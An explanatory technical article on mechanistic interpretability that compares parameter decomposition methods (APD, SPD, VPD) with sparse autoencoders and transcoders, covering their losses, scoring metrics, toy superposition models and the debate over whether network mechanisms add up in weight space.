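# Parameter Components and Sparse Dictionary Features Compared on the Same Models

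## What parameter components and dictionary features are, and how they are scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Even a small language model has tens of millions of learned numbers, so researchers first split the network into parts to study one at a time. Sparse dictionary methods split up the numbers the network computes while it runs. Parameter decomposition, which began with a paper in January 2025, splits up the learned numbers themselves. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran both kinds of method on the same networks, from toy models with known workings to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their results do not all agree, partly because of how each group trained and scored the methods.

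### Weights, activations and superposition

A neural network's *weights*, also called its parameters, are numbers learned during training and fixed afterward. Its *activations* are numbers it computes for each input. A typical step multiplies a list of activations $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfire, the company behind much of the recent work on parameter decomposition, likens activations to a model's "thoughts" and parameters to its code.

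The language models in these comparisons are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, the *residual stream*. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each token separately and compute

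$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Each entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$ is the activation of one neuron. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a four-layer model for their experiments in which $x$ has 768 entries and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons.

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One likely cause is *superposition*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. This is possible because a space of 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. As long as few concepts are present at once, the small overlaps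 between their directions add only a little noise. Superposition affects weights too, since the weights that process one concept share rows and columns with the weights that process others. A single neuron or matrix row is therefore a poor unit of explanation, and both families of methods try to find better ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small add-on network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. In one common form it computes

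$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the *latents*, or features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so at most $k$ latents are active on any token. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Each latent has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it turns on, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The dictionary has many more latents than $x$ has entries. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents, with $k$ as low as 32, for Pythia-160M, a small open language model whose layers output 768 numbers per token. Other SAEs replace TopK with a penalty on active latents, or with BatchTopK,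 which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens but lets the number on each token vary.

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network without describing the computation that produced them. A *transcoder* has the same shape but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \text{with training error } \|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}\|^2 .$$

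A trained transcoder can replace the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, ran the first rigorous test of this idea, on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Their transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, interpretability to human readers and matching the original model's behaviour. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose later added a *skip connection*, an extra term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ that handles the part of the layer's computation that a single matrix can do. This lowered the reconstruction error without making the latents harder to interpret.

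With one such transcoder for each MLP layer, a researcher has a set of *per-layer transcoders* (PLTs). A PLT latent in layer 2 contributes to the output of layer 2 and nothing else. In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), a latent still takes its input from one layer but can contribute to that layer's output and to the outputs of all later layers. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the latent activations at layer $\ell'$, Ameisen and colleagues write the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

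$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

In a four-layer model, a CLT latent in the first layer therefore has four decoder vectors and a latent in the last layer has one. CLTs can shorten explanations because, when a model builds up the same signal over several layers, a PLT needs a latent in each layer, while a CLT can use one latent for all of them. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with their largest CLT. They tested it on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with at most 80% confidence, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of them.

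A replacement can produce the same output as the original network by a different computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. A decomposition has *mechanistic faithfulness* if it matches the original network's output and computes it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues test for this by pushing the activations along a latent's direction and checking whether the original model and the replacement respond alike. CLTs are a particular concern because *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that they can turn a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts.

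### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights, which carry out its computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) combine all the weights into one vector and look for a set of vectors in the same space, called *parameter components*, that add up to it. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, they expect a single component to hold all of those weights. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

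Many sets of vectors add up to the same total, so the sum alone does not determine the components. Braun and colleagues add two conditions. The network should need as few components as possible on any one input, and each component should be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions within them. The requirement that the components sum to the network's weights is called *parameter faithfulness*. It is stricter than matching behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave identically. A transcoder cannot meet it, because its weights are new and need not be related to the original ones.

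Three methods from overlapping teams apply these conditions. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from January 2025, stores each component as a vector the size of the whole network, uses gradients to estimate how much each one matters on an input, and keeps a preset number of the highest-scoring components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced the method of the same name (SPD), which uses much smaller components, each a piece of a single matrix. SPD trains a function to predict which components the network needs on an input, and tests the predictions by removing components at random. AdVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), from April 2026, does the same but also searches for the most damaging removals and penalizes components that the network needs too often.

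### One training step of VPD

VPD leaves the target model's weights unchanged. It trains the pieces and a second neural network that predicts how much each piece matters.

The pieces come first. VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix called a *subcomponent*. Applied to an input $x$, it gives $(v_c^{\top}x)\,u_c$. The subcomponent is said to read along $v_c$, because it measures how far $x$ points in that direction, and to write along $u_c$, because it outputs that much of $u_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues used 3,072 subcomponents for a matrix that takes 768 numbers to 3,072 and so has rank 768 at most. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents have not yet captured.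 Including it keeps the sum exact throughout training, and a penalty on its squared entries drives it towards zero.

The second network, an eight-layer transformer, predicts *causal importances*; the target model has four layers. Its input is the activations that enter all 24 decomposed matrices. For every token, it outputs a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each of 38,912 subcomponents. A value of 0 means that wholly or partly removing the subcomponent should not change the model's final output on that token. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. The remainder is always assigned 0. SPD had used a tiny separate network for each subcomponent, with the single number $v_c^{\top}x$ as input.

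Leaving the remainder aside, the importances can serve directly as gates. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, put the result in one line:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c} g_c\,(v_c^{\top}x)\,u_c .$$

In this form, a subcomponent looks much like a transcoder latent, with a direction it reads, a condition for being active and a direction it writes. But the ungated subcomponents of a VPD decomposition must add up to the original matrix, and the model's own nonlinear functions stay in place between matrices. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP layer, including its nonlinear function.

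VPD tests the predicted importances by *ablation*, which means removing a unit or scaling it down to see whether the output changes. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, which leaves it unchanged. With importance 0, its mask is $r_c$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With importance 0.4, the mask lies between 0.4 and 1, and $r_c = 0.5$ gives 0.7. The target model then runs with the masked matrices, and VPD compares its next-token predictions with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training to reduce this divergence pushes the subcomponents to change and raises importances that were set too low.

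Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition mechanistically faithful only if every set of components that includes the important ones is enough to produce the original output. They give two reasons for not using a simpler check, which would switch off everything with importance 0 and test the output once. First, two subcomponents may push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both does no harm but removing only one does, so the network relies on them and both should count as important. Second, a decomposition that works like a lookup table could pass the simpler check perfectly. For every input in the training data, it would have a component that produces the right output on that input, with importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One further component would make the sum come out right. Such a decomposition contains no information about how the network works, and it fails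 when some of the supposedly unimportant components stay partly switched on, because they then interfere with the output.

This test is stricter than perturbing chosen directions, and no one can check it in full because there are infinitely many possible masks. VPD samples them in two ways. For the *stochastic* loss, it draws each $r_c$ uniformly at random and masks a random selection of the 24 matrices. Random draws estimate the average error fairly well but can badly understate the worst error. For the *adversarial* loss, a separate optimiser therefore adjusts the $r_c$ to make the error as large as possible. It takes three steps on every batch and carries its values over to the next. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this search, they could afterwards find permitted masks that did worse than random at reproducing the output.

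How strong the search should be is an open question. In a network with superposition, the circuits that an input does not use still add slight positive and negative noise, which mostly cancels out. An optimiser with complete freedom could remove only the negative noise and ruin the output of a decomposition that most people would call correct. In evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make every text in a batch share the same values of $r_c$, so that the search has to find flaws that recur across inputs. Under this test, the divergence of their finished decomposition rises from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 40.2 after 320. They consider this rise a weakness of the decomposition, but say that they do not know how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs.

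The reconstruction losses alone would allow a useless solution in which every subcomponent has importance 1 on every token and nothing is ever ablated. To discourage this, VPD adds a penalty on importance, which sums $|g_c|^p$ over all subcomponents and averages over tokens. During training, $p$ falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.4. The change matters most for small importances. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum when $p=2$ and about 0.4 when $p=0.4$, so by the end of training VPD strongly favours exact zeros.

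A further penalty grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent is important. Suppose one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs and is fully important on 1,000 tokens of a batch. Splitting it into two, each important on 500 tokens, leaves the first penalty unchanged. The frequency penalty multiplies each subcomponent's total $s$ by $\log_2(1+s)$, which gives about 9,970 before the split and 8,970 after it (in both cases before averaging over tokens), so the split pays. The complete loss is

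$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta},$$

with the coefficients that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their four-layer model. The training step ends with an update to all the vectors $u_c$ and $v_c$ and to the network that predicts importances. After training, a clustering procedure can join subcomponents from different matrices into full parameter components, but the subcomponents proved readable enough on their own that Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used it.

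### The scores

On a toy model with known mechanisms, the natural question is whether a method has found them. *Mean max cosine similarity* (MMCS) answers it by comparing directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For $n$ true vectors $w_j$ and learned vectors $p_c$,

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{c}\,\cos(w_j, p_c).$$

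Say the true vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a method learns $(2, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first true vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with $(2, 0)$ and 0.6 with the other, so its best match is 1. The second has similarities of 0 and 0.8, so its best match is 0.8. The MMCS is their average, 0.9.

The MMCS ignores length, so the vector $(2, 0)$ received the maximum score although it is twice as long as it should be. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey therefore also report the mean L2 ratio, which divides the length of each best match by the length of the true vector and averages the results. The ratio here is 1.5, whereas perfect recovery would give 1. The MMCS also ignores surplus units. A third learned vector that matched nothing would not lower it, so a high value shows that the learned units include the true mechanisms, but not that the other units are meaningful. When the true mechanisms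 are unknown, researchers use the same formula to compare two runs of one method with different random seeds.

For language models, sparsity and output quality are reported together. *L0* is the average number of units active on a token. The designer of a TopK dictionary sets it directly. In VPD it emerges from training and depends on the threshold for counting a unit as active, such as an importance above 0 or above 0.1. *Cross-entropy (CE) degradation* is the model's cross-entropy loss with the replacement in place minus its original loss. The loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A rise of 0.1 means that the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) has fallen by about 10%, and a rise of 0.3 means a fall of about 26%. Some papers give the rise as a percentage of the original loss. The degradation also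 depends heavily on whether a study replaces one layer or all of them, because errors in early layers feed into later ones.

*Intruder detection* tests whether a person can make sense of a unit, which nothing above measures. It doesn't require anyone to describe the unit in words. In the version from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), a judge sees five short passages, four that activate the unit and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the unit's range of activation strengths, and the score is the average over these tenths.

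Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 SAE latents from a small language model and were right 65% of the time, or 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Language models can stand in for human judges, though imperfectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, but the humans mostly found the latents easier to interpret than the model did. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got only 27% right. Because an intruder score depends on the judge and the strength of the examples as well as on the unit, scores from papers with different judges are hard to compare. Applying the test to VPD also requires using causal importance in place of activation strength and choosing a cut-off for it. The test only covers when a unit is active, so a unit can have a clear set of activating passages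 even if its effect on the output is obscure.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

All of these numbers depend on the network under study. Errors have more layers in which to build up in a deeper model, and a better-trained model has more performance to lose. Bushnaq and colleagues compared a measure of output quality for their small model with a published figure for an SAE on GPT-4, and noted that the comparison assumes both models were trained with similar compute efficiency. Comparing methods on the same model removes the need for this assumption.

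Methods must also be compared at the same sparsity, because any method can improve its reconstruction by using more units. Setting every VPD mask to 1, for example, recovers the original weights except for a tiny remainder. Researchers therefore either fix L0 or plot degradation against L0 and see which method's curve is lower. Even then, the ranking can depend on how a study counts units, because a PLT latent, a CLT latent and a subcomponent differ in size.

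Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained SAEs and transcoders on the same model, with the same 8 billion tokens and the same values of $k$, so little differed except the training target. They had a language model write an explanation of each latent and measured how well the explanation predicted which tokens activate that latent. On Pythia-160M, with 32 of 32,768 latents active, the accuracy was 74.6% for SAEs and 85.4% for transcoders. The rise in cross-entropy loss was about the same, at 1.10% and 1.23%. Looser sparsity or longer training can hardly explain the transcoders' higher accuracy.

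Comparisons between dictionaries and parameter decomposition are harder to control in this way. Cao and colleagues come close to equal settings. Within each of their three language models, every method decomposes the same weight matrix into the same number of units, trains on 2 billion tokens and ends with an average L0 of 32. Other studies give the methods different amounts of training. Even equal settings can favour one method. Transcoders usually learn to match each layer's output, while VPD learns to match the final prediction, so a test of the final prediction scores VPD on its own training objective. Tuning is even harder to equalise. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting when VPD is applied to a new model, three of them extensively, so a poor VPD score on an unfamiliar model may be due to the method or to badly chosen settings.

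## Toy model of superposition: five features in two dimensions

The smallest network in these tests has ten weights and five biases. Elhage and colleagues designed it in 2022 as a demonstration of superposition, and it computes

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b).$$

Each input $x$ is a list of five numbers, called features, most of which are zero. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. The matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, so it maps the five features to two numbers, and its transpose $W^{\top}$ maps those two back to five. The network is trained to reproduce its input.

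Each column of $W$ is the direction in the plane that represents one feature. If the inputs are sparse enough, the trained columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose the columns have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.9. Multiplying by $W^{\top}W$ gives 0.9 for that feature, about 0.28 for the two neighbouring features and about −0.73 for the other two. A negative bias pushes the two values of 0.28 below zero, so ReLU sets all four incorrect outputs to zero. The bias also lowers the correct output, but slightly longer columns can make up for this.

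Braun and colleagues treat the five columns as the network's true mechanisms. For each feature $c$ they define the matrix

$$Z^{(c)} = w_c\,e_c^{\top},$$

where $w_c$ is column $c$ of $W$ and $e_c$ is a list with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. This matrix keeps column $c$ and sets the others to zero. The five matrices add up to $W$, and each has rank one. When only feature $c$ is active, using $Z^{(c)}$ in place of $W$ barely changes the output. On the way in, the other columns would have been multiplied by zero, and on the way out they would have added only interference, which the bias and ReLU remove.

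This argument relies on the same conditions that APD and SPD train for (the components sum exactly to the original weights, few are active on each input, and each is simple). The toy model can therefore show whether a method finds the decomposition that best meets its own criteria, but not whether those criteria are right. Standard matrix methods still fail this test. Singular value decomposition returns at most two components for a matrix with two rows, so it cannot find five.

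### How well APD and SPD recover the columns

Both teams also used a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The table gives their mean max cosine similarity (for direction) and mean L2 ratio (for length). A perfect score on either is 1. The last two rows are for a variant with an extra layer, on which APD failed.

| Model | Method | Cosine similarity | L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 ± 0.000 | 0.893 ± 0.004 |
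| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.993 ± 0.002 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 ± 0.003 | 0.935 ± 0.001 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.010 ± 0.007 |
| 5 in 2, with identity layer | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.992 ± 0.010 |
| 40 in 10, with identity layer | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.031 ± 0.001 |

Neither score reflects the number of surplus units. In the five-feature run that Bushnaq and colleagues show in detail, SPD had 20 subcomponents. Five matched the five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

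APD found the right directions, but its columns were about 11% too short in the small model and 6% too short in the larger one. Its components still summed to $W$, so the missing length must have ended up in other components. This fits the explanation that Braun and colleagues suspect. APD trains a few selected components to reproduce the target's output, including its interference noise, while penalising the size of their singular values, so a component can lower the loss by taking on small amounts of several mechanisms. SPD neither fixes the number of active components nor penalises singular values, and its column lengths are within about 1% of the true lengths on the two basic models.

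APD was also hard to tune, especially on the two-dimensional model, probably because five features interfere more heavily in two dimensions than in ten. To get a good result in two dimensions, Braun and colleagues had to compute the importance estimates from APD's components instead of from the target model. This change did not help in other settings. When Apollo Research announced APD, it wrote that the results had taken a lot of tuning and still showed some mixing of mechanisms. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same answer with different random seeds.

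A third parameter-space method, from *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), also split a five-feature model into one rank-one subnetwork per feature. Its reconstruction error was 19%. Its developers expected this error to fall in higher dimensions, where more directions can be nearly perpendicular.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

No published study appears to have run both families on the same trained copy of this model. The closest evidence for dictionaries comes from Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, which trained a larger network of the same form, with 32 features and 8 hidden dimensions. Each feature was active 5% of the time, and the training loss weighted each feature slightly less than the one before. The network represented the 22 most important features and did not represent the other ten at all.

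Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the eight hidden activations. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's true direction, ignoring sign. With TopK set to 4, the SAEs recovered all 22 features on each of three random seeds. The share recovered fell to 53% with TopK at 6, 23% at 9 and 11% at 13. Over the same range, the reconstruction error fell from 0.0106 to 0.0003, so the SAEs that reconstructed the activations best recovered the fewest features. One likely reason is that eight suitable directions are enough to reconstruct any vector in eight dimensions, so an SAE with 13 active latents can reconstruct the activations well without finding the true directions.

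*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found a related dependence on sparsity in SAEs trained on 50 features in 40 dimensions. The decoder directions overlapped least when L0 roughly equaled the true number of active features. APD has a similar weakness, because a poor choice of its preset number of active components makes the mechanisms hard to find. SPD removes that setting but still needs a suitable weight for its importance penalty.

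Shrinkage also occurs in both families. Bal compared TopK SAEs with SAEs that use an $L_1$ penalty on the total size of the active latents. With about four latents active, the $L_1$ version recovered 77% of the features. Bal then kept each SAE's choice of active latents and adjusted only their sizes to reduce the reconstruction error. The sizes rose by 22.5% on average in the $L_1$ version and hardly changed in the TopK version. Short columns in APD and weak activations in $L_1$ SAEs both occur with a penalty on size, so shrinkage seems to come more from the training loss than from the choice between weights and activations.

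A latent can match a feature's direction and still fail to activate for that feature. When Bal presented each feature on its own, 2 of the 22 matched latents in a TopK-4 SAE never became active, although their cosine similarities were above 0.9999. In a TopK-13 SAE, 17 of the 22 never became active. Bal traces the failures in well-trained SAEs to pairs of features stored in exactly opposite directions. Under a score that ignores sign, the same latent matches both features, but it can activate for only one of them. The five-feature model would not have this fault because its features form a regular pentagon, which has no opposite corners.

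These figures don't show which family does better on the toy model, because Bal reports the share of features above a threshold while the SPD and APD papers report an average similarity, and the networks differ in size and training. The figures do show that a well-tuned dictionary can find the feature directions, which are also the columns that SPD finds, so both families can give essentially the same result on the basic model.

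### Adding an identity layer

Bushnaq and colleagues made a variant in which the two families should disagree. They inserted an identity matrix $I$, which leaves its input unchanged, between the two existing steps:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} I\,W x + b).$$

In the five-feature version, $I$ is a two-by-two matrix of rank two, so decomposing it takes at least two rank-one pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expected seven subcomponents, five for the columns of $W$ and two for $I$. SPD found those seven, and in the larger version it found 40 for the columns of $W$ and 10 for $I$. The two pieces of $I$ are important on almost every input. The choice of pieces is arbitrary, since any two perpendicular directions in the plane give a valid pair. The two are best read as one component of rank two.

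A transcoder trained on the identity layer could learn five latents rather than two, with each one reading and writing along a different feature's direction. Only one latent is needed when one feature is active, so this solution is sparser than SPD's. A larger dictionary could be sparser still by giving common combinations of features their own latents. Critics of sparse dictionaries often point to this *feature splitting*, in which the units found depend on the size of the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues support this half of the comparison by argument, since their experiment tested only parameter decomposition.

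The difference comes from how the features are represented in each matrix's input. $W$ receives them as five separate numbers, so the piece $w_1 e_1^{\top}$ outputs zero when only feature 2 is active, and removing it has no effect. $I$ receives them as five overlapping directions in a plane, so a piece that reads along the first direction also responds to the others. No bias or ReLU directly follows $I$ to remove this interference. $W^{\top}$ also receives overlapping directions, but each of its pieces writes to a separate output, where the bias and ReLU can remove the interference.

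### Three directions that add up to too much

Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, worked out a small example of the same conflict. Take a network that represents three features in two dimensions and multiplies them by the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The three features point in evenly spaced directions:

$$v_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.866\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_3=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.866\end{pmatrix}.$$

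A natural decomposition would have one piece per feature, $5v_iv_i^{\top}$. Each piece does the right thing to its own feature, because $5v_1v_1^{\top}$ turns $v_1$ into $5v_1$, exactly as $M$ does. But the three pieces add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.25&-2.165\\-2.165&3.75\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.25&2.165\\2.165&3.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}7.5&0\\0&7.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

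The total is 7.5 times the identity, which is 1.5 times the original matrix. The same calculation is further off in the pentagon, where five pieces that each copy one feature correctly add up to 2.5 times the identity.

Reducing the factor from 5 to 10/3 makes the three matrices add up to $M$, but the first piece alone then turns $v_1$ into only $3.33v_1$, and the missing $1.67v_1$ comes from the other two. All three pieces would therefore have to count as important even when only one feature is active, which is worse than using two pieces for the whole matrix.

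Other choices of pieces have the same problem. The three directions satisfy $v_1 = -(v_2+v_3)$, so any matrix that turns $v_2$ into $5v_2$ and $v_3$ into $5v_3$ must also turn $v_1$ into $5v_1$. So $M$ can't be edited to stop processing the first feature and still process the other two correctly. A transcoder can do this by switching off a latent, because its latents have their own thresholds and don't have to sum to a fixed matrix.

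Heimersheim agrees with the APD answer here, which is to treat $M$ as a single component. One argument for this, which Heimersheim credits to Bushnaq, is based on description length. The matrix contains four numbers, so if the plane held an enormous number of feature directions, listing a component for each would take far more information than writing down the matrix.

One critic of this answer argued, in a discussion of SPD, that five features passing through a rotation or an identity matrix should appear as five rank-one maps. Bushnaq disagreed because the network does the same thing to the whole plane and performs no separate operation on any of the features. The two sides differ over what a decomposition is for. The dictionary's five units are more informative about which concepts pass through a layer, but their number would mislead someone who wants to know what the layer's weights do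 to those concepts.

### Do mechanisms add up?

The example matters beyond identity matrices because APD and SPD assume that a network's weights are a sum of mechanisms, each of which works without the others. Heimersheim calls this assumption *weight linearity* and doubts that the early successes support it. In the basic toy model, each of the ten entries of $W$ lies in one column and so belongs to only one mechanism. The other clear success, a small network that the APD team wrote by hand, divides just as cleanly into mechanisms. In a real model, many mechanisms probably share each neuron, and Heimersheim thinks the assumption could fail there.

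A neuron's response to one input can depend on a weight that might belong to another mechanism. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. When $x_2$ is 0.8, the output starts to rise once $x_1$ passes 0.2. Without the weight on $x_2$, the output stays at zero until $x_1$ passes 1.

Heimersheim also describes a weaker requirement, based on Bushnaq's idea of mechanistic faithfulness. For a network with mechanisms A, B and C, it asks only that some set of weights would implement each combination, such as A and B without C. Weight linearity adds that these sets must be related by simple addition:

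$$\theta_{ABC}=\theta_{AB}+\theta_C=\theta_A+\theta_B+\theta_C .$$

A network could meet the weaker requirement but fail this one. Its mechanisms would then be real and separately removable, but a method that requires an exact sum would not find them cleanly.

Bushnaq's main reply is theoretical. In the mathematical constructions that Bushnaq and others have proposed for networks that compute in superposition, the weights of the separate circuits add up to the network's weights, and Bushnaq reports being unable to find a general construction in which they don't. The circuits interfere with one another because the weights of one respond slightly to the activations of another, but each still has its own vector in parameter space. Bushnaq adds that although superposition allows more features than dimensions, a network cannot have more circuits than weights.

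That limit would allow three pieces in Heimersheim's example, which has four weights. They are ruled out because each piece must work alone and the others must be removable. The constructions are better evidence, but they show how a network could compute in superposition, and a trained network may do it differently.

The critic of SPD also objected that the exact sum leaves very little for the method to discover. For any one matrix, the critic argued, SPD can only find a set of independent input directions or return the whole linear map. The toy results fit this description, with five subcomponents for five separate inputs and one rank-two block for the identity. Bushnaq answered that nonlinear functions change the outcome. If a matrix feeds neurons that switch on and off, SPD should usually split it into many subcomponents, potentially more than it has rows or columns. Bushnaq conceded that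 no toy model in the SPD paper shows this directly, but offered a preliminary result from a tiny language model, in which one matrix had split into far more active subcomponents than its larger dimension.

Even when the mechanisms do add up exactly, that may not be enough to identify them. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a theoretical network with 64 rank-one circuits in eight groups. Adding together the circuits in a group gives another rank-one matrix, so eight merged pieces have the same sum as the 64 separate circuits and do no worse on the importance penalty. VPD adds a penalty on frequently used subcomponents to break such ties. Cao and colleagues instead use the network's activations to choose among the many possible decompositions. They left VPD's sum and ablation losses out of their method after finding that the effects were mixed or negative.

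Heimersheim complained partly about the lack of test cases, since no trained network was known to compute in superposition as the theory describes. The APD team had built a residual MLP for this purpose, with 100 functions on 50 neurons, but it probably doesn't qualify. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) has since presented a better candidate, a trained network that closely resembles one of the theoretical constructions. Its developers plan to test APD, SPD and other methods on this network, using it as a known answer.

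## Compressed computation: one hundred functions on fifty neurons

The toy model of superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, but it does little with them beyond copying them to the output. Braun and colleagues wanted a test in which the computation itself is crowded, so they trained a network to apply 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its input is a list of 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and the correct output for each is

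$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i).$$

Each feature has its own fixed random direction $e_i$, a vector of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The network adds these up into a residual stream $r=\sum_i x_i e_i$, runs one MLP layer, adds the result back to $r$, and reads off output $i$ along $e_i$:

$$\hat y_i = e_i^{\top}\bigl(r + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,r)\bigr).$$

Training changes only $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. The residual stream already carries $x_i$, so the 50 neurons only have to supply the 100 values of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

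A network that gave each function its own neuron could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this naive solution and spread each function over several neurons. Computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons, by relying on few functions being active at once, is usually called *computation in superposition*. Braun and colleagues used the name *compressed computation* instead because they suspected, but could not establish, that their network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should.

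### What APD and SPD found in the two matrices

Braun and colleagues checked a decomposition by comparing *neuron contributions*. A neuron's contribution for a given feature is how strongly it reads the feature multiplied by how strongly it writes to that feature's output. Each feature therefore has 50 contributions, one per neuron, and a good component should have the same contributions for its feature as the original network.

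APD started with 130 components, because some always die during training. For each of the 100 functions, it found a component that used the same neurons as the network does. The neurons' contributions were somewhat too small, mainly because APD has to activate a preset number of components per batch, and some batches had fewer active features than that. Braun and colleagues also removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed when they spared the components for the active features, but the error rose sharply when those were among the ones removed. Some components also held part of a second function, so removing them made the output worse whenever that function's feature was active.

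An APD component covers both matrices, so this result implied that $W_{\text{out}}$ divides into 100 pieces just as $W_{\text{in}}$ does. Using SPD, which splits each matrix separately, Bushnaq and colleagues instead found 100 subcomponents in $W_{\text{in}}$, one per feature, but only 50 in $W_{\text{out}}$. Many of those 50 were important even when only one feature was active, so they interpreted all 50 as one component of rank 50, like the identity matrix in the previous toy model.

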